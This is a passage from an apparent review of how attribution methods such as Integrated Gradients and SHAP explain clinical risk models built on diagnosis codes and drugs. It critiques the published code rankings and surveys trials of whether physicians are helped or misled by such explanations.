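Du and colleagues started from the average instead and multiplied it by max(0, 1 − k/n), where n is the number of times the code occurs and k is a threshold the user chooses. Codes that occur k times or fewer score zero. The table shows the scores these rules give codes A and B, with k set to 30, the minimum frequency in the published asthma list.

| Rule | Used by | Code A | Code B |
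|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Placido and colleagues | 10 | 4 |
| Sum × log(N/n) | Kotula and colleagues | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| Plain average | – | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Average × max(0, 1 − k/n) | Du and colleagues | 0.0097 | 0 |

Each adjustment reverses the unadjusted ranking. The threshold matters as much as the rule, because with k = 10, code B would score 0.1 and rank first again.

A study must also choose how to combine the scores when a code appears several times in a patient's record, as some may be positive and others negative. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (2026), a study of heart failure, takes each patient's highest score for a code, averages these over the cohort and leaves out codes that fewer than 1% of patients have. If a patient's three entries for one code score −0.04, −0.03 and 0.05, the code counts as 0.05, although the scores sum to −0.02,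 which lowers the predicted risk. Codes that are recorded more often also have more chances of a high score.

*Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026) averages the absolute values of patients' scores. If an input adds 0.2 to the risk of half the patients and subtracts 0.2 from the risk of the other half, its average is 0.2 with this method but 0 when the signs are kept. The absolute average shows that the model uses the input, but not whether the input raises or lowers risk.

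### Pancreatic cancer in Denmark and among US veterans

Placido and colleagues trained their models on dated diagnosis codes from the Danish National Patient Registry, which covers hospital contacts from 1977 to 2018. After filtering, they had 6.2 million patients, of whom 23,985 developed pancreatic cancer. They also trained models on the records of about 3 million US veterans, including about 3,900 with pancreatic cancer. The veterans' records were shorter but much denser, with a median of 188 codes over 12 years, compared with 22 codes over 23 years in Denmark.

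The best Danish model, a transformer, predicted cancer within 36 months with an area under the curve of 0.879. The best model trained without the codes from the last three months before diagnosis reached 0.843. The Danish model did much worse on the veterans, at 0.710, and a new model trained on their records reached only 0.775.

Placido and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the 36-month prediction and added up the scores over the records of patients who developed cancer. They ranked the codes separately for records ending 0–6, 6–12, 12–24 and 24–36 months before the diagnosis. For records ending within six months of diagnosis, the top codes included jaundice, diseases of the bile ducts, abdominal and pelvic pain, weight loss and tumours of the digestive organs. Type 2 diabetes contributed more the earlier the records ended. Epidemiologists had already linked diabetes to this cancer,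 and a doctor would expect a risk factor to appear earlier than symptoms.

The pattern is plausible, but the change in ranking alone is hard to interpret. Jaundice usually appears late in the disease, so it is in few records that end two years before diagnosis. Diabetes would then move up the list even if its own score stayed the same.

Summing also gives more weight to patients with fuller records. Placido and colleagues made many records from each patient's history, each starting at the first code, ending at a different point, and containing at least five codes. A patient with 18 codes, the median for Danish cancer patients, can supply up to 14 such records. These patients had about four codes each in the three months before diagnosis and about one in the three months before that, so the ranking for the last six months depends heavily on the final weeks.

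Placido and colleagues warn that a code for a tumour of the digestive tract, entered just before the diagnosis, can indirectly refer to the pancreatic cancer itself, so they also trained models without the most recent codes. A high score for the tumour code may faithfully reflect how the model made its prediction, but it is weak evidence that the model can detect the cancer early.

The list includes only patients who developed cancer, so it doesn't show how often the same codes raised the predicted risk of people who didn't. Abdominal pain could score highly in both groups. Integrated Gradients also doesn't measure correlation. The check-up code that helps a network discount fatigue, for example, gets a negative score even though it isn't correlated with the cancer. Yet Placido and colleagues describe a positive score as a sign of positive correlation with pancreatic cancer, and the blood-clot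 study describes its scores in much the same way.

The American and Danish rankings partly overlapped, with jaundice, diabetes, abdominal pain and disorders of the pancreas, bile ducts and liver important in both. The models used about 2,000 codes, so two random lists of 50 would share only about one, and chance can't explain the overlap. Shared weights can't explain it either, because each country's model was trained on its own records. The overlap is the study's best evidence that the lists reflect something about patients, though any gastroenterologist would name most of the shared codes.

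Differences in the data may account for some of the mismatch. The veterans were 86% men. In Denmark a diagnosis code was enough to count as a case, but the American data also required an entry in the cancer registry, because only 32.4% of veterans with a pancreatic cancer code had one. The Danish data also mixed two versions of the ICD without translating between them, so one disease could have an old code and a new one, each with its own score.

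The less expected entries included gallstones and acid reflux. Placido and colleagues suggest that gallstones might inflame the pancreas before the cancer develops. They also suggest that reflux drugs such as omeprazole might affect the pancreas by increasing the hormone gastrin.

#### Adding medications

Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, extended this work to drugs. They used the records of 15.9 million veterans, including 19,426 with pancreatic cancer. When they excluded data from the last three months before diagnosis, the area under the curve for predicting cancer within 36 months was 0.822 with diagnoses and drugs together, 0.789 with diagnoses alone and 0.763 with drugs alone.

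Zheng and colleagues ranked codes by how often they scored near the top of a record, regardless of the size of the score. For each record, they marked the 10% of codes with the highest scores. They then divided the number of times each code fell in that group by the number of times it occurred. A code that occurs in 400 records and reaches the top 10% in 100 of them gets 25%. An enormous score in one patient therefore counts no more than any other score in the top 10%. But tiny scores also count if they are among the highest in their record, and a code that occurs only once gets 100% if it ranks high there. The published lists nevertheless consist mainly of common diagnoses and drugs, so they may also have removed rare codes.

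| Rank | Diagnosis | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood pressure | Lisinopril |
| 2 | Diabetes | Simvastatin |
| 3 | Disorders of blood fats and other metabolic disorders | Hydrochlorothiazide |
| 4 | Acute pancreatitis | Aspirin |
| 5 | Chronic ischaemic heart disease | Metformin |

The drug column largely repeats the diagnosis column, because doctors prescribe lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure, simvastatin for high cholesterol and metformin for diabetes. Agreement between the two columns is therefore not independent confirmation. The lower half of the diagnosis list includes psoriasis, arthritis and glaucoma, which few doctors would name as signs of pancreatic cancer.

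Jaundice is missing from the top ten, although it ranked highly for veterans in the 2023 study. Leaving out the last three months probably explains this, but the ranking rule also changed, so we can't tell from the two lists how much either change mattered. High blood pressure ranks first, perhaps partly because it indicates age, even though the model also receives the patient's age. *PANCDetect* (2025), which applied Integrated Gradients to pancreatic cancer in three other American databases, matched each case to five controls of similar age, sex and location. Matching makes it harder for a code to rank highly only because it is more common in older people.

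Zheng and colleagues calculated these scores on the 1,000 records with the highest predicted risk and the 1,000 with the lowest, all from the training data, and published the top ten for high-risk patients. They chose extreme cases because the model was confident about them, and wrote that for correctly predicted cancers "we would expect the attributions to look reasonable". The choice makes practical sense because a screening programme would invite high-risk patients, but it also makes the scores more likely to agree with medical knowledge. Zheng and colleagues advise caution because each score depends on the other codes in the record and the drugs may only indicate underlying disease.

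### Asthma and anaemia

Du and colleagues developed BERT-LER on a dataset of 75 million patients, using about half of them for pretraining. They tested its explanations on two tasks. One was to predict the results of blood tests for anaemia, using a public dataset of 6,739 patients from Stanford. The other was to predict whether adults with controlled asthma would lose control of it in the following year.

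BERT-LER predicted anaemia results with an area under the curve of 0.910. Childhood, very old age, female sex and functional gut disorders pushed the prediction towards an abnormal result, and a high red blood cell concentration pushed it towards a normal one. Du and colleagues found published support for each of these. They found no clear link to anaemia for any of the top features from RETAIN, an older network with built-in attention weights. Yet RETAIN predicted the same results with an area under the curve of 0.800, so it must have used something informative. Either its attention weights don't reflect what it uses, or it relies on signals that look irrelevant to a doctor.

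The BERT-LER scores also strongly associated the drug hydroxyurea with anaemia, though Du and colleagues report only limited support for this in the literature. The association is plausible, because doctors give hydroxyurea to people with sickle cell disease, who are usually anaemic already, and the drug can suppress the bone marrow. A literature check depends on where the researchers look, so an association with weak published support may still be right.

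The model was weaker for asthma, with an area under the curve of 0.682, but it outperformed a tree-based XGBoost model (0.647) and logistic regression (0.594). Its top features were mostly familiar: codes for asthma of various severities, inhalers, obesity and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). RETAIN and XGBoost produced similar lists, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of Integrated Gradients, although all three models learned from the same records.

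Albuterol appeared several times in the list because it has many codes. The number of entries therefore overstates how many different drugs matter, and any single albuterol entry shows only part of the drug's share.

The way the outcome was defined may also partly explain this list. Patients counted as having lost control of their asthma if, during the following year, they had at least two outpatient visits with an asthma code or at least six prescriptions for a rescue inhaler such as albuterol. Past asthma codes and albuterol prescriptions would predict this outcome in anyone who simply keeps seeing the same doctor and renewing the same prescription. The scores could therefore be faithful and the list plausible even if the model learned little about worsening asthma.

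The high rank of COPD is a clearer warning. Du and colleagues explain it by the overlap between the two diseases and the risk of severe respiratory events. But their study rules excluded anyone with evidence of COPD before the prediction date, and the model saw only codes up to that date. The code should not have been in the input, yet it occurred often enough to pass the minimum frequency of 30. Perhaps the exclusion required more than a single code, or perhaps the filter failed. The presence of COPD in the list should prompt a check of the data, but it is easy to accept because it agrees with medical knowledge.

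The scores for ages 10–19 pointed towards better control, which Du and colleagues connect with research showing that adolescents have fewer flare-ups than younger children or older adults. But the study excluded patients under 18, so this group contains only 18- and 19-year-olds unless the recorded age refers to an earlier date.

Du and colleagues warn that the ordering of a laboratory test is itself informative. Doctors order some panels mainly for hospital patients, so a test can indicate how ill someone is whatever the result. They partly separated the two effects by training a version of BERT-LER that knew which tests a patient had but not the results:

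| Task | With results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 0.910 | 0.787 |
| Loss of asthma control | 0.682 | 0.676 |

The test results clearly matter for anaemia. For asthma they add so little that the confidence intervals overlap, which weakens the physiological explanations that Du and colleagues offer for individual tests. For example, they propose that healthy kidneys are associated with better asthma control, because higher values of two kidney markers lowered the predicted risk. This explanation fits the filtration rate, which rises with better kidney function, but not blood urea nitrogen, which usually rises when the kidneys are failing.

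Du and colleagues also replaced the zero baseline with the average embedding for each category, because the zero baseline inflated the scores for age, sex and race. They attribute the inflation to these entries always coming first in the record. Their reason for the change is sensible, but the published importance of race and age depends on the new baseline. They call their validation qualitative and leave formal tests of faithfulness and stability to future work.

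### Alcohol and substance use disorders

Lee and colleagues used BiPETE, their transformer, to predict alcohol and substance use disorders in 65,643 patients with depression and 9,310 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They ranked codes by the ratio of each code's average score among true positives (patients the model correctly predicted would develop a disorder) to its average score among true negatives (patients it correctly predicted would not). They read a ratio above 1 as a sign of higher risk and a ratio below 1 as a sign of lower risk. They dropped codes whose two averages had opposite signs, and codes that appeared in fewer than 1% of either group.

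The ratio does not support this reading, as some invented averages show:

| Average in true positives | Average in true negatives | Ratio | Reading | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | Higher risk | Raises it in both groups |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | Lower risk | Raises it in both groups |
| −0.04 | −0.01 | 4 | Higher risk | Lowers it in both groups |
| −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.25 | Lower risk | Lowers it in both groups |
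| 0.04 | −0.01 | – | Dropped | Raises it in one, lowers it in the other |

The second and third readings are wrong. Lee and colleagues' result tables give the ratios without the two averages, so readers can't tell which published entries have this problem. The ratio also becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero. The highest ratio in the PTSD group, 270, is for nerve damage in the leg, a code that only 50 cases and 146 controls had.

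Dropping codes with inconsistent signs removes those whose effect depends on the rest of the record. For example, a painkiller might raise the predicted risk for patients with repeated emergency visits and lower it for those recovering from planned surgery. Researchers choose transformers partly because these models can learn such combinations, so the rule may discard some of what distinguishes the model from a simple one.

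Scoring only correct predictions hides the codes that lead to wrong predictions. Suppose BiPETE flags 100 patients mainly because of a hydrocodone prescription, and only 30 of them develop a disorder. The analysis includes the 30 correct predictions but leaves out the 70 false alarms, which would teach a developer more, so hydrocodone looks like a reliable sign of risk.

BiPETE's advantage may also come from the timing of visits rather than the codes. In the depression group, the area under the curve was 0.883 when the model was given only the order of visits and 0.965 when it was also given how many days ago each one took place. Timing may be truly informative, or the records of cases and controls may differ in timing because of how the researchers selected them. Lee and colleagues kept the dates fixed along the Integrated Gradients path, so the scores for codes can't show which explanation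 is right.

### Why a plausible list is weak evidence

A match with medical knowledge supports an explanation only to the extent that a wrong explanation would have failed to match. Suppose a faithful method produces a plausible list of diagnosis codes 90% of the time and an unfaithful one does so 60% of the time. Someone who considered the two equally likely before seeing a plausible list should be only 60% confident afterward that the method is faithful. If unfaithful methods produced plausible lists 10% of the time, the same result would justify 90% confidence. The published studies give several reasons to think that wrong explanations often match medical knowledge.

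Readers can find support for almost any code once they have seen it in the list. Lee and colleagues offer a mechanism for nearly every entry in their tables. They say a sprained ankle raises the risk in the PTSD group because pain leads to self-medication, while a disorder in the continuity of a bone lowers it because patients get regular medical supervision. Either explanation would fit either injury. In the depression group, the antibiotics vancomycin and metronidazole are signs of higher risk, and cefazolin and amoxicillin of lower risk. They support the lower-risk finding partly with experiments on alcohol-drinking rats.

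Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is also listed as protective, with a ratio of 0.01. The paper cites evidence that naloxone programmes save lives, but surviving an overdose is a different outcome from not developing an addiction. The most telling entry is flatulence, whose ratio of 0.064 indicates lower risk by the paper's own rule. Yet it is listed in the table of high-risk codes, and the text explains why it and similar chronic conditions would raise the risk.

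Zheng and colleagues interpret metformin just as flexibly in the pancreatic cancer study. They introduce it as a drug that researchers have associated with a lower risk of the cancer. When it appears among the most predictive drugs for high-risk patients, they explain it as a sign of high blood sugar, which raises the risk. That explanation is reasonable given how doctors prescribe metformin, but a score in either direction could have fit the literature.

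A second weakness is that simple counts may produce the same list. Suppose software ignored the network and gave every recorded code a random score between 0 and 0.1. Summed over thousands of cancer patients, these scores would rank the codes almost exactly by frequency. Abdominal pain and diabetes would probably rank high, and the list would look sensible. Placido and colleagues note that their diabetes finding agrees with how often the code occurs in patients with and without the cancer. This supports diabetes as a predictor, but it also means a reader could have found the link without a neural network or Integrated Gradients.

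In Lee and colleagues' PTSD group, a naive Bayes model reached an area under the curve of 0.936, close to BiPETE's 0.965, although its results varied widely between test folds. Naive Bayes treats each code as independent evidence, so much of the difference between the two classes may lie in whether individual codes are present or absent.

Researchers sometimes remove implausible entries before the check. *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure* (2024) applied Integrated Gradients to the words in clinical notes. "In", "to" and "with" scored as important, but the researchers removed them before presenting the top 20 clinically meaningful terms. Such words are useless to a clinician, but if they did influence the predictions, a developer would want to know that the model was responding to writing style.

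Finally, a faithful score can expose a flawed model even when the highest-scoring terms look medically sound. In *Sequential Representation of Sparse Heterogeneous Data for Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Chaturvedi, Rashid and colleagues (2023) predicted a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. The strongest terms in their logistic regression included the diabetes drugs metformin, glipizide and Glucophage (a brand name for metformin). They point out that doctors had prescribed these drugs before the formal diagnosis, so the model was partly finding people whom a doctor was already treating. They nevertheless conclude that agreement with medical knowledge fosters trust in the models.

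Mortality models have the same fault when they use codes for do-not-resuscitate orders, as Ramadan and colleagues showed. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* (2020) recommends excluding these codes and those for palliative care. It also recommends using the flag in American records that marks diagnoses present on admission. A do-not-resuscitate order is clearly associated with death, so a check against medical knowledge alone would not exclude the code.

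A plausible list also doesn't mean that the model predicts well. Kotula and colleagues reported "nothing by mouth", chemotherapy, transplanted tissue and dialysis among their most important terms, all reasonable signs of a seriously ill patient. But they had chosen to explain the simplest of their models that used notes. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.158, the lowest of the six models they compared, while a model without notes reached 0.199.

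### Stronger designs

Researchers can make the comparison a stricter test by listing the known risk factors before they calculate any scores. The list should give each factor's codes, expected direction and time window, such as diabetes raising the risk of pancreatic cancer one to three years ahead. They should then report the misses as well as the hits. Placido and colleagues had a suitable list of 23 known risk factors but used it only to train a comparison model. If each factor had one code, 50 codes picked at random from 2,000 would include about 0.6 of the 23 on average, so finding 12 in the top 50 would be strong evidence that the scores are plausible. The 2026 heart-failure study comes closest to this design, because it checked whether the scores picked up established risk factors before looking at which other codes ranked highly.

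Blinded rating would prevent specialists from making up explanations to fit the scores. They would get the codes in random order, without scores, and say whether they expect each one to raise the risk, lower it or do neither. In the 2024 study of clinical notes, an expert judged the words together with their scores. None of the studies of disease models described here used blinded raters.

Decoy codes would measure how easily a reader finds support in the literature. The researchers could mix the ten top codes with ten equally common codes that scored near zero, then have someone who doesn't know which are which search the literature for all 20. If the search supports nine of the real codes and eight of the decoys, the support means very little. None of these studies planned such a test, but flatulence in the high-risk table was in effect a decoy, and the literature check did not catch it.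 Researchers can also add a made-up code to patients' records at random before training. Such a code should score close to zero on average, and if it ranks highly, the ranking rule or the network is picking up noise.

Comparing a network's top codes with those from logistic regression, or with plain counts in cases and controls, shows what the network adds. Du and colleagues published lists from RETAIN and XGBoost beside their own, but none from logistic regression. Chaturvedi and colleagues printed the top terms from logistic regression, but explained their neural network with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of Integrated Gradients, and only for parts of two patients' records. Placido, Zheng, Lee and their respective colleagues also trained simpler models, but compared only how well the models predicted. The codes on which the lists disagree are the most useful to examine, because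 a deletion test can show whether the network relies on them.

New candidates need a separate study in other data, with a method that can adjust for age, other illnesses and how often patients see a doctor. Placido and colleagues trained a second model in another country, which shows that a pattern recurs, but both models could share the same bias. Their suggestion about reflux drugs was partly tested when Zheng and colleagues added prescriptions to the veterans' records. Omeprazole, which Zheng and colleagues had also named as a possible risk, was not among the ten most predictive drugs. This is a weak test, because the drug could have ranked just below the top ten and the veterans' data were not new. A proper test would compare pancreatic cancer rates in people who took omeprazole and similar people who did not.

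## Studies of physicians who review or use explanations

Physicians can test an explanation by judging whether it makes medical sense, which measures its plausibility, or by making decisions with and without it, which measures whether it helps. An explanation can be plausible without helping, because a sensible-looking list of diagnosis codes may persuade a physician to accept a wrong prediction.

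### Physicians' judgements of a mortality model

The closest published test on diagnosis codes is Chi and colleagues' *Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting the Mortality* (2023). Their network predicted death within 30 days from Taiwanese insurance claims covering 168,693 patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital between 2002 and 2010. They explained the network with Deep SHAP, a variant of SHAP. No study of Integrated Gradients on diagnosis codes seems to have used the same design.

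The comparison had four steps:

1. The researchers drew 402 patients at random and took five records for each, one from a cardiac arrest and the four before it.
2. Eight physicians scored the records from 1 (high probability of death within 30 days) to 4 (very low), with two physicians for each record. They did not know what had happened to the patients or how the model had performed. If their scores differed by more than one point, two of the paper's authors decided.
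3. For each code, the researchers took its share of the records scored 1 and subtracted its share of the records scored 4. Pneumonia appeared in 31.4% of the first group and 6.4% of the second, so its importance was 25.0.
4. They calculated the same figure for the model, replacing the physicians' scores with Deep SHAP values. Records above 0.25 counted as high risk and records below 0.10 as low risk.

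| Diagnosis | Importance from physicians | Importance from Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Acute respiratory failure | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Pneumonia | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| Sepsis | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Shock | 19.8 | 32.3 |
| Acute kidney injury | 9.4 | 13.9 |
| Heart failure | 8.0 | Not in top ten |
| Urinary tract infection | Ranked 365th | 5.9 (ranked 6th) |

The two lists have the same top five codes and share six of their top ten. This is better evidence than a literature search by a model's developers because the physicians gave their answers before they could see any results.

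The physicians estimated the risk for whole records, without seeing explanations or judging individual codes. The researchers then ranked the same records by what appears to be the total Deep SHAP value of their diagnoses. A method that got each total right but divided it among the codes at random would have produced the same ranking. The test therefore mostly compares which records the model and the physicians rate as high-risk. Integrated Gradients would probably have done about as well, since its scores must also add up to the change in the model's output.

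The result for urinary tract infection is hard to interpret for the same reason. Chi and colleagues suggest that the analysis was misleading here because the infection often occurs with dangerous conditions. Of the patients with this code, 23% also had pneumonia and 19% had acute respiratory failure. The high rank shows that the model's assessments of these records differed from the physicians', but the infection's own score may have been small.

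Ranking the codes by frequency would have given a similar list. In the sampled records with a death within 30 days, the four most frequent codes were respiratory failure, sepsis, pneumonia and shock, which are also the top four in both rankings. Lower ranks are less certain, because the physicians' list puts cardiac arrest 7th but the table comparing the two rankings puts it 11th.

Other studies ask physicians for their opinion of the explanations. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), physicians read short written arguments about why a patient had lost consciousness. They found arguments built from attribution scores more plausible and easier to understand than arguments about what would have changed the diagnosis. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians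 at one institution gave SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6 on seven questions. The paper warns against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. Physicians might well give similar ratings to ranked diagnosis codes even if the network had not used them.

### Agreement among the raters

If physicians disagree, no explanation can match all of their judgments. Chi and colleagues don't report how often their two raters agreed. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked three dermatologists to rate explanations of skin diagnoses on a five-point scale. Their agreement was moderate for correctness (kappa 0.42) and fair for informativeness (kappa 0.37), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

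A simpler case shows what such a figure implies. Suppose physicians say whether each code on a list should raise the risk, and the right answer is "yes" for half of the codes. Two physicians agree on 70% of them, which is a kappa of 0.4. If each physician is right with probability q, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7

This gives q = 0.82, so a fully correct list would match one physician on only 82% of the codes. This ceiling is higher than the 70% on which the physicians agree, because two physicians who both make errors disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the correct answer. Comparing the list with the majority view of three physicians would raise the ceiling to 91%.

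The calculation assumes that physicians' mistakes are independent. If they all learned the same wrong thing, adding raters won't remove the error, and a correct explanation will score lower for contradicting them. In the cardiac arrest study, combining hundreds of records should have averaged out much of the random disagreement for common codes. It would have helped less with cardiogenic shock, which appeared in only 17 of the records that physicians scored 1.

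In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* (2026), nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images with explanations and said whether each explanation matched their own reasoning. On average, they agreed at least somewhat 96.9% of the time. This can't show whether they would have rejected a bad explanation, because the set included no deliberately wrong ones.

### Decisions with SHAP scores

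*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) is the trial that most closely resembles showing physicians a ranked list of codes. It included 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each written case, saw the software's advice, and decided again. The software gave its result alone, with SHAP scores, or with both SHAP scores and an explanation in clinical terms.

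Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either other format. They also rated the software's usability higher, at 72.7 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for SHAP scores alone and 60.3 for the result alone. The findings probably apply to Integrated Gradients too, because physicians would also see a signed score for each item in the record.

But if the clinical text makes both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive, greater acceptance helps some patients and harms others. Adding a sentence of medical reasoning to each code will probably make the list more convincing, even if the sentence is unrelated to how the network made the prediction.

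*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) used real diagnostic software to test whether 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians could understand SHAP scores. Clinicians need to understand the scores to use a list of codes well, but a clinician who fully understands a score can still rely on a wrong prediction.

### Decisions with explained images

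Larger and more rigorous trials mostly use images. Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each. They gave every physician predictions from the same model, and randomly assigned each to see either the prediction and its confidence alone, or those plus a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

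Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. Predictions raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. The prediction alone gave the largest gain, 25.8 points, and the written explanation the smallest, 17.7, although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet only the heatmap and the written explanation significantly increased the physicians' confidence.

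Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to medical expertise. Another reason may be that the physicians were right in only one case in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A hospital physician who reads a list of codes for a familiar disease starts with much higher accuracy, so wrong predictions may reduce it more.

The danger was clearer in the trial's separate experiment, in which 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the model was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6.

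Two smaller studies also found that most of the benefit came from the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. SmoothGrad is related to Integrated Gradients because it averages gradients, in its case over noisy copies of an image, but a map of pixels is much harder to read than a list of named diagnoses.

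Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's predictions, and to 14.3 when the model also showed parts of similar images, but this further drop was not statistically significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had used its predictions unchanged.

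The averages hid large differences between clinicians, some of whom did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved. Neither experience nor anything else measured beforehand predicted who would benefit, but with only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a useful predictor. A hospital that introduces lists of codes may therefore need to check how they affect individual users.

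### Can explanations expose a faulty model?

A small average gain might still be worthwhile if explanations helped physicians recognise bad predictions. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

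Each participant saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw image explanations. Accuracy without a model was 73.0%, and the table shows the changes from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
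| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but it does show that explanations fell well short of making up the loss. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

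This carries over only partly to diagnosis codes. Physicians might more easily notice that a model is responding to age from a list with "age over 80" at the top than from a highlighted patch of bone. But a biased model can also produce a list that looks normal. For example, if a hospital's billing habits make the code for chronic lung disease a sign of pneumonia in the training data, a physician who sees that code ranked first has no reason to be suspicious.

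In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians during simulated cases. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look appreciably longer at any of the four types of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. They also did not look more at the explanations they rated as useful. A physician who is already suspicious may go back to the patient's chart rather than study a ranking of codes.

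Supporting material can make physicians less critical of a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with it. When correct advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But the share who resisted incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%.

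If the citations caused both changes, they raised accuracy by 43 points in the first situation and lowered it by 57 in the second. They would then improve overall accuracy only where the first situation was more than about 1.3 times as common as the second. The figures compare advice with and without a citation, and the two may have differed in other ways. Citations also differ from attributions, but a busy reader could similarly take a list of familiar diagnoses beside a risk score as a sign that someone has checked the answer.

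### The dispute over bedside use

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to improve decisions about individual patients. A physician usually can't tell whether the explanation for one case is right, and so falls back on intuition. If jaundice ranks first for a patient with suspected pancreatic cancer, the physician will find that convincing whether or not the network used the code. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend focusing instead on rigorous validation, which means testing a model's predictions on new patients, where it was developed and elsewhere.

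Better attribution methods would not necessarily answer this objection. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk that Ghassemi gave in 2020, describes an experiment in which people who could see a model's formula were less likely to catch its obvious errors than people who saw only its output. The formula was a completely faithful explanation, so faithfulness alone did not protect people from missing errors. The experiment was not about medicine, but the results for biased models are consistent with it.

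Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to this and six other criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Their most relevant argument here is that the objection applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody can be sure what the model detected in a highlighted area, whereas each input in a health record has a clear meaning. If body mass index and glucose are highlighted, a physician can consider whether it makes sense for the model to rely on them, and can report a suspicious pattern to the developers.

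Most of the trials used images, which seriously limits the evidence against explanations. There is also some evidence that the form of an explanation matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the case than with explanations based on typical examples. However, that study compared two kinds of explanation, so the more helpful kind may still be no better than giving no explanation.

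But a clear label does not show how the model uses the input. A scratched cornea is a familiar injury, yet the mortality models may have used its code as a sign that the patient was stable. Cinà and colleagues suggest that a physician may reasonably distrust a prediction if the explanation presents a worrying laboratory result as harmless. With Integrated Gradients, that result could score near zero just because the baseline has a similar value, and the physician would then reject a prediction that had taken the result into account.

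Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations can be used alongside validation. They accept that explanations can't replace clinical trials, but point out that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Ghassemi also supports using explanations to audit models for bias, so the two sides agree on much of what developers should do.

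Ghassemi differs from Cinà and colleagues over what a physician should see. Validation might show that a model is right for 95 patients in 100, but that average doesn't identify the five it gets wrong. Ghassemi would tell physicians when a model is likely to fail, for example because the patient differs from those in the training data. This warning doesn't need attribution scores. Cinà and colleagues would instead train physicians to use explanations properly. They compare the problem with p-values, which researchers often misuse but have not abandoned. Their argument is fair in principle, but the trials described here did not test whether such training prevents over-reliance.

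A trial with three groups of physicians could settle much of this for diagnosis codes. One group would see only the predicted risk, the second would also see the codes Integrated Gradients ranked highest, and the third would see the risk with equally plausible codes chosen from the same record without using the network. Some of the predictions would be wrong. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit over the first group would come from a reminder of the patient's history, not from information about the model.

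Such a trial would need about 1,470 decisions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, and more if each physician made several decisions. Physicians' accuracy on cases the model gets wrong would need a separate sample-size calculation, because only those cases show whether an explanation helps physicians overrule the model.
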